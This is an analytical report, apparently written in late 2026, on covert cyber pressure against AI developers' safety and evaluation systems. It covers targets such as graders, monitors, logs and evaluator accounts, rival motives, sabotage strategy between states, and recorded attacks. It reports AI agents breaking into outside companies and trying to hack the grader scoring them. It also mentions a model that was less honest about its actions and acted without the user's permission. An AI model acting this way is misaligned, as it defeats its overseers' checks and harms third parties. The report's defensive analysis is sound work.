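# Covert cyber pressure on AI developers' safety and evaluation systems

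## What could be attacked, and what counts as covert pressure

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. The results help them decide whether to keep training a model, let their own staff use it or release it to the public. Safety and evaluation infrastructure means everything these decisions depend on: the people, accounts, test sets, sandboxes (isolated computing environments where a model can act without affecting outside systems), graders, logs, monitors and reports.

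During 2026, several developers, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), promised to tie more of their conduct to such tests and to let outsiders check them. These public promises, called safety commitments, give test results more influence over which models developers release and when. A rival company, a foreign government or anyone else with a stake in the outcome may therefore have more reason to interfere with the tests in secret. The likelihood of interference depends partly on what an intruder would find.

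### From test design to release

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model keeps to what people want. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. Because internal test results stopped the release, someone able to improve those results unnoticed might have got the model released.

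OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company's models now move from research to use by its own employees and then to release, with a safety review before each move.

A review starts with test design, in which staff choose the tasks, write or buy the questions and decide which score will block a model. Outside suppliers do some of this work. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Meta has used Irregular, a security start-up, to test models' hacking ability. Each supplier presumably keeps some of the test material or results on its own machines.

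The test then runs in a sandbox. OpenAI builds its sandboxes from virtual machines with restricted privileges, inside network barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Infrastructure engineers maintain these systems, along with the suppliers of the underlying cloud services and software. A supplier's settings can determine whether the barrier holds. When Meta's Muse model reached the internet and broke into another company, Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has begun replacing third-party software with its own, which should reduce the number of outsiders it has to trust.

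Testers also need access to the model, which they reach through accounts while the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) stay on the developer's clusters. Since October, some of those accounts have belonged to outsiders. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. An intruder who took over one of these accounts could see much of what Anthropic's risk teams see.

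Graders, and the monitors that run alongside them, are also possible targets. A grader is a person or, more often at this scale, a program that marks what the model did. Monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer) for signs of misbehaviour. Graders have already been targeted, unexpectedly by the models being graded. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's own agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the swarm also tried to hack the grader scoring it.

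Logs record everything the model did. Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and such a review can find only what the logs still hold. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for live monitoring that can alert a person on call and pause a run automatically. This is a sensible precaution against a misbehaving model, but it also allows anyone who can forge an alert to stop a run.

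Staff then condense the logs and scores into a report. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Before publication, this process produces drafts, reviewers' comments and passages that the company plans to redact.

In the last step, someone makes a decision based on the evaluation results. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer has authority over some of these decisions. These decision-makers rely on a summary of graded runs, which may reflect a false entry made at any earlier step.

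### Four aims of covert pressure

Covert pressure is hidden or deniable action meant to change a developer's safety decisions or their credibility. An action is hidden if the victim never notices it, and deniable if the victim notices but cannot prove who was behind it. Four purposes of such action need separate treatment because they call for different defences.

Spying on evaluations is the least disruptive form of attack. A competitor that learns of a failed test weeks before the public does can time its own launch around it, and someone who learns the test questions can prepare a model for them. Spying alone is a borderline case because it may never change the developer's decision. It becomes pressure when the spy uses the information to influence what the developer does next.

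Altering evaluation results is an integrity attack, which changes data, models or results, whereas theft only copies them. An attacker may want a dangerous model to pass so that he can use it, or a sound model to fail so that its developer loses months.

An attacker who disables the tests takes the sandbox, the grader or the monitors out of service when the developer needs them. Leaking, the fourth aim, usually takes the form of a hack-and-leak, in which the attacker steals private material and publishes it, often selectively, to damage its owner. The material can be genuine. For example, a leaker could publish an early draft with an alarming figure and leave out the correction made after later checks. A leaker could also exploit redactions. METR may publicly dispute a cut that Anthropic demands, without revealing what the passage contained, and the public then knows that something is missing.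 A leaker could publish the missing passage or a forgery of it.

Security engineers sort the same harms by the property that an attack destroys. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. It fails if an intruder copies secret test questions from an evaluator's server. If a model is then trained on the answers, its score no longer measures its ability. Integrity means that data and systems remain as their owners left them. It fails if someone edits a grader so that it marks deceptive answers as honest. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. It fails if an attack takes down the test cluster in the week before a release review.

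The effect of an outage depends on what a developer does when test results are missing. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so a test that cannot run should hold the model back. Under Anthropic's published rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow a new model into temporary internal use before its audit is complete, subject to conditions. The same attack could therefore delay a model at OpenAI but leave one in use at Anthropic without a finished audit.

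### What falls outside the definition

Lobbying also aims to change what developers do. Amodei's essays are an example, but he publishes them under his own name. A campaign that hid its funders would be closer to covert pressure, though it wouldn't require breaking into any computer systems.

Governments and courts can put much more pressure on developers than lobbyists can. Amodei has proposed that regulators should be able to block a model's release, or even its training, if they find the risk unacceptable. That power would affect safety decisions more than most intrusions could, but the developer would know who had used it and could contest the order. Press scrutiny is also overt. After the *Wall Street Journal* made enquiries, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test.

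Developers' dealings with their own evaluators are harder to classify. Reuters reported in October, in a story that CNA carried, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Those talks were private and directly relevant to the credibility of the findings. They differ from covert pressure in that the evaluator knew who was asking and could refuse or complain.

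Ordinary crime can look identical to covert pressure from the victim's side. A gang that encrypts an evaluation server for ransom disables the tests as thoroughly as a saboteur would, but it wants money and has no view on the model. Telling the two apart requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose behalf. Investigators often cannot do this, so the purpose of many recorded attacks is a guess even though their effect is clear. Nobody has shown that a person directed the agents that attacked their own grader in July, so that incident is evidence that graders are exposed, but not much evidence about whether rivals or states want to target them.

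Stealing model weights differs from covert pressure because a thief can run the model without influencing anyone's safety decisions. Both operations can begin with the same intrusion, since a cluster that holds the weights may well hold test results too. But they leave different traces and do different damage, and making theft harder does not necessarily make tampering harder.

### Commitments that give tests and outsiders more weight

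The promises of late 2026 differ a good deal in how much they would let a test result, or an outsider's finding, decide.

The pledge on embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators with standing access inside a developer, has gone furthest in practice. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. By 15 October METR's team of six was at work. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and company practice, and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. The team works apart even from METR colleagues who collaborate with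 Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation limits how far a break-in at METR's own offices would reach.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and SecureBio, in the lowest, needs approval before it publishes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that the developers have not delivered the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He is right that there are gaps, such as model architecture. But outsiders now hold credentials and can publish conclusions that the company would rather not see, which gives attackers two new targets.

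A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in its 29 September guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. It also asked developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which such findings block further work. By 18 November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Because a safety case has to cite evidence, such as test results, it gives that evidence more influence and also shows a saboteur what to corrupt.

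The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also dated 29 September and signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is broader and looser. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company therefore chooses who produces the outside findings that its board committee receives.

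Published risk reports turn internal results into public claims, which an attacker can then try to discredit. It is less certain that the reports keep companies in check. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and thinks independent audits would only partly fix this. Such audits would also mean that more people and machines hold the unpublished version.

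Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, that it had delayed its next model, and news outlets reported the delay at the start of December. In the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment as the main reasons, and added that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier and exempts work on alignment,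 security and safety, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough. Relying on Anthropic's judgement also makes an attack on the schedule harder to plan. No published test score triggered the delay or will end it, so an attacker who wanted to lengthen or shorten it would have to sway the company's leadership rather than change a number. The 14-day wait is slightly different because it creates a short period in which a bad finding about a new model could still change how the company uses it.

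Policy has also moved away from automatic triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a rule that would have stopped it from training a model past a certain capability unless it could be certain of safety, and adopted more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's latest proposal, made on 30 November, would instead set industry-wide limits on capability, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the common benchmarks would include perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. If several companies agreed to be bound by a shared measurement, one falsified figure could hold back a competitor or let a model through. These limits are still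 only proposed, and the autumn's commitments have done more to widen outside access than to make scores binding, although GPT-6.1 Astra shows that scores can decide a release without a binding rule.

### RAND's scale of attackers

How well a developer could withstand any of this depends on the attacker. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level can probably stop most operations by attackers in the matching class or below.

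| Security level | Matching class of attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations | A hundred people, one year, up to $10 million |
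| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An SL5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 one, and the states behind it can use access and tools they have built up over decades. The third class matters here because it includes insiders, and an embedded evaluator with a company laptop has an insider's access.

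RAND designed the security levels to protect model weights from theft. Its attacker classes apply easily to other targets, since a state agency has the same staff and budget whether it wants a model or a test result, but the levels themselves apply less well. Weights fill a very large file, so a developer can hinder a thief by limiting how fast data may leave the cluster. That limit does nothing against an intruder who changes one score or copies one draft report. Ideally, weights also stay in a few closely guarded places, whereas test material passes through suppliers, evaluators, reviewers and board members. A developer could protect its weights at SL4 and still send its draft findings to a small evaluator whose office network would not stop a competent professional attacker.

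## The argument for expecting attacks, and the case against it

The argument that stronger safety commitments will attract covert pressure has four premises:

1. Safety commitments make certain test results decisive.
2. Somebody would gain from learning those results early or from changing them.
3. Some of those who would gain are able to break in.
4. Secret interference costs them less than open opposition.

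Each of the four premises has some support, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and considered them independent, would see only about a 41% chance that all four are true.

### Results that decide something

The premise about decisive results fits best where a developer has made an if-then commitment. Such a commitment requires the developer to have particular safeguards in place if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, as an introduction published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American policy institute, explains. An attacker can learn from such a rule which measurement to target.

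Developers' current promises are looser. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results, but no automatic trigger forced it to, and no score will end Anthropic's present delay. Results influence decisions, but an attacker can't be sure which result will matter. The people he wants to fool also have other evidence and can rerun the test.

A company's engineers are probably more likely to rerun a safety test after a bad surprise than after a good one. A fail stops a launch, so they will look for a mistake in the test, whereas most of them hope for a pass. A false pass may therefore go uncorrected for longer than a false fail, though fewer outsiders would want one. Spying depends least on how the company responds to a result, because seeing the result early is useful even when it doesn't settle the launch decision.

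### Who would gain

In *AI Integrity*, the policy researchers Banerjee and Aarne (2026) come closest to ranking the likely attackers. They consider who would tamper with a frontier model or its training data, either to make the model worse or to plant hidden behaviour in it, and think states are the most likely to try. States have large budgets, stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. But a state caught attacking an American company can expect diplomatic consequences and perhaps retaliation, which discourages such attacks. States also have a limited supply of secret flaws and may not want to use one up on a minor target.

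Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely attackers. Insiders have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution. Terrorists would mostly have to rely on crude methods, such as planting bad text in public data sets. Criminal gangs are rated lower, because tampering with a model pays much less than theft or ransom. The list also includes misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models could corrupt the training of a successor, but attacking a grader takes less skill, and OpenAI's agents tried it in July.

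Test records are a different target from models. Competitors and the developer's own government both have an obvious interest in these records, but the ranking omits both parties. The motives below are inferred from each party's interests, not from recorded operations.

| Actor | False pass | False fail | Delay | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | A model it has tampered with reaches users | The other side's best model stays unreleased | Time to catch up | Knowledge of the model's abilities becomes public, and the developer loses trust |
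| Developer's own government | A model it wants for military or intelligence work arrives sooner | Grounds for taking more control of the developer | Time to prepare rules or defences | Public support for the policy it prefers |
| Competitor | Little, unless the release goes badly wrong | The other company loses a launch | Weeks of extra sales | Customers and investors turn away from the other company |
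| Hired hackers | A fee, if a client wants this | A fee | A fee | A fee, or a price for the stolen material |
| Ideological group | A group that wants faster progress gets a release | A group opposed to AI gets a stoppage | More time to campaign | Evidence and publicity for its cause |
| Insider | A launch, a bonus or an escape from blame | A halt to a model he thinks dangerous | Time to finish work or win an argument | Public warning, revenge or money |

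A rival state has an obvious interest in making a model falsely fail an evaluation, and a less obvious one in making a model falsely pass. Banerjee and Aarne count model evaluations among the defences against tampering, so a state that has planted hidden behaviour in a model would want the evaluation to miss it. They describe a similar attack on the filters that remove poisoned training data, in which the attacker replaces a filter with a less accurate one. But a well-made backdoor stays dormant during testing, so an attacker who trusts it has no need to tamper with the test.

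The developer's own government can usually get what it wants by asking, buying or passing a law. It might still spy on a company it suspects of hiding results, but altering a score would be an odd choice when it can restrict the model openly.

Competitors have the clearest commercial motive, but a company caught breaking into another's test systems would face prosecution and probably lose large customers. Leaking test results could also hurt the company that leaked them, because an alarming result about one model might lead to stricter rules for every developer.

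Hired hackers weaken two of the usual reasons for not expecting attacks. They sell skill to clients who have none, and they make the crime somewhat harder to trace to the client. *AI Integrity* ranks criminals low because integrity attacks earn them little, but a client's fee would make such attacks more profitable.

An ideological group would probably gain most from a leak. The group wouldn't have to alter anything, the leaked material may need no explanation, and such groups often want publicity. Changing a test result without being noticed takes more skill, and it wouldn't attract supporters if it stayed secret.

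Insiders range from an engineer with a grievance to the head of the company. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a precedent for what concentrated, unaccountable power can do. An executive who wants a model released can produce a false pass without breaking into anything. A new commitment also gives executives a new motive, because a failed test that once caused some discomfort now stops a launch. Foreign states wanted to know about leading models long before companies made such commitments, so commitments may increase the motive to interfere most inside the company.

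### Means and price

States almost certainly have the means to carry out such attacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) judged that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) called security at most AI developers "remarkably lax". Both are informed opinions rather than measurements, and Anthropic has since delayed a model partly to secure its weights. But an attacker who couldn't reach the weights might still reach test records at a supplier or an evaluator.

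The claim that covert action has few consequences for the attacker is more open to dispute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say in *Superintelligence Strategy* that covert attacks on AI projects bring little diplomatic fallout. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney partly agrees, because states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while a missile strike on a civilian data centre would be far outside accepted conduct. Investigators may also have trouble identifying the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make this harder, because it could imitate another country's coding style and habits.

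Attackers could still misjudge the reaction. Delaney warns that AI now matters so much to economic and military power that a victim may read an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. In their joint essay, he and Wildeford note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. No country would do that over an altered test score, but the victim of an intrusion knows only that someone has broken into a leading AI developer, and may have to guess how far the intruder meant to go.

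The comparison with open action also depends on who is acting. The US government can order an American company to hold back a model, but a foreign state cannot, so covert action may be its only way to influence the decision. Secrecy hinders a state that wants to make a threat, however, because the other side has to notice the damage before it can take it as a warning.

### Sabotage as a strategy between states

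*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, has shaped most of the debate about sabotage of AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of a state watching a rival get close to superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control, so the watching state has a reason to disable the project before it is finished. Each government knows that the others reason like this, so none should dare to rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by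 analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think states will behave this way anyway, and want governments to make the standoff more stable.

The threats escalate in stages. A state begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It can then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally to wider hostilities. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja name is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation with no human researchers involved.

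Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. Three RAND analysts responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He added that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially since no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. The three analysts feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

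Wildeford and Delaney made the comparison with nuclear deterrence explicit. Defenders can see a nuclear launch coming, cannot mistake it for anything else and know who ordered it. AI progress comes in small steps, some of them out of sight, and nobody can be sure an attack on a data centre would work.

A further objection is that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, reached this conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, among them that the deterring state can monitor the forbidden activity and that its threat outweighs what the other side stands to gain. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and go back to an earlier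 saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on at a slower pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that their critics were judging the proposal by the wrong standard. Under MAIM a state sabotages a project because it finds the project threatening, not in retaliation for an attack, so it doesn't need to know who attacked whom. A developer that fears sabotage may choose a less risky path even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They added that law and military deterrence often work without precise limits, and that most complaints about escalation apply to any race for superintelligence.

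Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks. Given both, he thought it 60% likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The attacks matter more to a developer's security team than the American response does, and the first two figures alone give 42%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements about a future confrontation. They cover physical attacks as well as cyberattacks and are not tied to a date.

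Much of the criticism concerns whether sabotage would deter anyone or stop a project, but states might try it even if it would do neither. The tabletop exercises cast doubt on whether MAIM would bring stability, but players in them did turn to covert sabotage when the stakes were high. Games with invented stakes can't settle how real governments would behave, and Mazarr sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing currently thinks in these terms.

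### From training runs to safety tests

MAIM is aimed at training runs and data centres. Applying it to safety tests takes a further inference, which is strongest for spying. A state that plans to act when a rival's models can do research unaided has to find out when they can, and it can't learn this from the number of chips in a data centre. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms and other improvements may matter as much as hardware, and that a state that misreads ordinary activity could launch needless sabotage. A developer's own capability tests measure what the foreign state wants to know, so they would be worth stealing even if no safety commitment depended on them.

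Falsifying a test could also be an easy way to cause delay. A saboteur who corrupts a training run has to do enough damage to matter while the developer watches the run's performance curves. If he makes a safety test raise a false alarm, the developer might choose to stop work. The delay would last only until someone repeated the test, which might take days. A series of faults in different tests could take longer to resolve.

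A state may not need to break in. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted malicious code in American training runs, and that the claim alone might stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. Someone could also claim to have altered a set of test results. The developer would then have to prove that nobody had, which is hard without logs that both sides accept as complete.

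Another argument in the debate implies that a developer could make a crisis more violent by securing everything. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a standoff based on sabotage needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for rival states to observe and interfere. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very hard to attack covertly, states could threaten only ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

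That is a weak reason to leave test records exposed. A rival can learn how capable a model is from results that the developer publishes or shows to inspectors, and accurate results are more useful to the rival than ones a third party may have altered. Other strategists want AI projects to be harder to disrupt anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry resilient enough that an attacker would gain little. Mazarr would add formal pledges by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's progress.

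### Would a pause calm rivals?

If fear drives sabotage, restraint ought to reduce it. Barnett and Scher trace the motive to two fears, that a rival's AI will upset the balance of power and that it will escape control. A credible pause would ease both, and might lead others to pause too. In RAND's mathematical model of the race, the decision to speed up is a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, and when a leader stops, everyone behind it has less to lose by being cautious. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown.

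An announced pause is hard for rivals to trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects voluntary moratoria, and Hendrycks and Khoja later explained that wary rivals were unlikely to accept them without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers adds that a state which fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress. A foreign intelligence service could therefore suspect that the pause is a cover for continued work. It would want to check, and logs showing which models a developer is testing would be good evidence. So a pause can increase the motive for espionage even as it reduces the motive for sabotage, at least until the developer offers some other proof that it has stopped.

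Competitors that are behind would also have a reason to prolong a pause. A competitor six months behind gains from every week that the leader waits, and a false alarm shortly before the pause was due to end could extend it by a few more weeks. The attacker would be taking a considerable risk, because a developer that discovered the trick might decide that restraint had made it a target and abandon the pause. A rival that mainly feared a loss of control over AI would have even less reason to interfere, since it needs the safety tests to be accurate.

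Anthropic's delay covers only one company's training run and does not bind the rest of the American industry, so a foreign government worried about an American lead would see little change in that lead. Commercial competitors would notice the effects sooner and have more to gain from prolonging the delay.

### Better targets and older motives

An attacker with limited time also has to choose between test records and other targets. Stealing weights yields a working model, and stealing research secrets may show how to train the next one. A test result loses much of its value once the model is released. Wildeford and Delaney thought that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind, and a state that can copy its rival's models has less reason to sabotage them. The copies may not be enough, since China has fewer advanced chips to run them on. Still, a state with a limited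 supply of secret software flaws would presumably use them to steal weights first.

This argument gives more reason to doubt a dedicated attack on tests than an opportunistic one. An intruder who broke into a developer's network for the weights can also read evaluation reports with little extra effort. But altering the scores would create another chance of discovery and put the theft at risk, so a careful thief would probably leave them alone.

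Leading developers also attract intruders whether or not they make commitments. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is the job of intelligence and military cyber agencies, even when little is at stake. Recorded attacks on AI companies began well before the commitments of autumn 2026. A break-in at Anthropic next month would therefore fit the argument without confirming it, since it could also have happened if Anthropic had made no commitments.

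Another reason for doubt is that few cases of sabotage are known. In 2025 MIRI asked why nobody could yet observe states sabotaging AI progress, apart from export controls. Banerjee and Aarne offer an answer in a footnote. They consider investment in such attacks unlikely at current levels of capability, because the United States and China are not yet in an urgent race and AI is not yet instrumental to developing weapons. They find it plausible that AI will soon become central to weapons and their development, and they would expect states to attempt sabotage once AI systems are as strategically important as critical infrastructure. Successful covert sabotage would also leave nothing to observe, but anyone who counts both attacks and their absence as evidence for the same belief is no longer testing that belief.

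### How far one intrusion should change a belief

A small calculation shows which incidents would help to settle the question. The figures are illustrative and don't estimate real rates of attack.

Suppose that someone starts with a 20% belief that safety commitments attract targeting. During the following year she learns of an ordinary intrusion, in which somebody broke into a developer's network and took whatever was within reach. She had thought such an intrusion 90% likely if commitments attract targeting and 80% likely if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells her to weight each possibility by how strongly it predicted the news:

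(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

Her belief has barely moved, because she expected a break-in either way.

Now suppose that the intruder had ignored the weights, the customer data and the source code, and gone only for evaluation records. She had thought this 10% likely if commitments attract targeting and 2% likely otherwise:

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.020 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 56%

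The intrusion was improbable on either view, but it was five times as probable on one as on the other, and her belief depends on that ratio. The ratio is also the number most open to argument, because people attack evaluation records for reasons that have nothing to do with commitments. A developer's rival may want the answers to a benchmark, a criminal may stumble on an evaluator's poorly protected server, and a model under test may attack its own grader. If such cases raised the lower probability from 2% to 8%, the same intrusion would raise her belief only to about 24%.

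A year without a reported attack aimed at evaluation records would barely change her belief. With the original figures, it would fall from 20% to about 19%, and by less if victims overlooked or concealed half of the attacks.

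## Recorded attacks on AI developers and their suppliers

AI developers attract ordinary thieves and spies anyway, so most break-ins are weak evidence of covert pressure. Three tests help to pick out stronger evidence:

1. Hostility: did somebody act without permission and against the victim's interests?
2. Target: was the intruder after a safety or evaluation asset, such as test results, a grader or an evaluator's account?
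3. Link: does the timing of the incident, or the material the intruder wanted, connect it to a safety commitment?

The hostility test excludes the 2026 break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI that Diario de Cuyo described, which were carried out by researchers from the security firms Cathedral and Hacktron AI. It also excludes the accidents in which models under test attacked real companies. The target test concerns what an intruder wanted, which may differ from what they could reach. Someone who copies a whole mailbox may pick up a test report without caring about it. Timing alone is weak evidence for the link, because developers announced so many safety measures in the autumn of 2026 that almost any break-in during those months would fall within a few days of one.

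| Case | Hostile actor? | Safety or evaluation asset the target? | Link to a safety commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging, 2023 | Yes | No sign of it; the hacker took design details | No |
| Phishing of people tied to one US AI organisation, May 2024 | Yes | Unknown | None known |
| Trade secrets taken from Google, charges in 2024 and conviction in 2026 | Yes | No; data-centre technology | No |
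| LiteLLM and Mercor, spring 2026 | Yes | No sign of it; the thieves took training data and company records | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear; the users seem to have been curious | Partly; evaluation work gave access, but the users wanted the model | Weak; they got in on the day Anthropic announced a restricted release |
| Attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, December 2025 to August 2026 | Yes | Partly; safeguards stood in the way of other crimes | No |
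| Recorded meetings at OpenAI, September 2026 | Alleged | Unknown | Timing overlaps; known content points elsewhere |
| Second LiteLLM compromise, October 2026 | Yes | No; cloud passwords and access to AI models | No |

The table lists a selection of publicly reported cases, none of which passes all three tests. Six of the eight clearly involved a hostile actor, and prosecutors allege one in a seventh, the case of the recorded meetings. Most fail the test for target because the intruders wanted technology, money or the use of a model.

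### Two early cases

By April 2023, a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stolen details about the design of its technology. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024, in a story relayed by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed upcoming technologies, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government.

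Anthropic published the first if-then policy by a major developer in September 2023, some months after this intrusion, so the hacker can't have been reacting to such a commitment. The case is useful mainly as a baseline because it shows that people were breaking into AI developers before there were any of these policies to undermine.

The phishing campaign of May 2024 was much narrower. Somebody posing as a user having trouble with an AI tool emailed fewer than ten people a file carrying SugarGh0st RAT, malware that gives its operator remote control of a victim's computer. According to the *Security Brief* from Proofpoint, the email security company that found the campaign, all the recipients seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* remarked that phishing is rarely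 so precise. Wikipedia's *SugarGh0st RAT* lists OpenAI employees among the targets and says the aim was to obtain non-public information.

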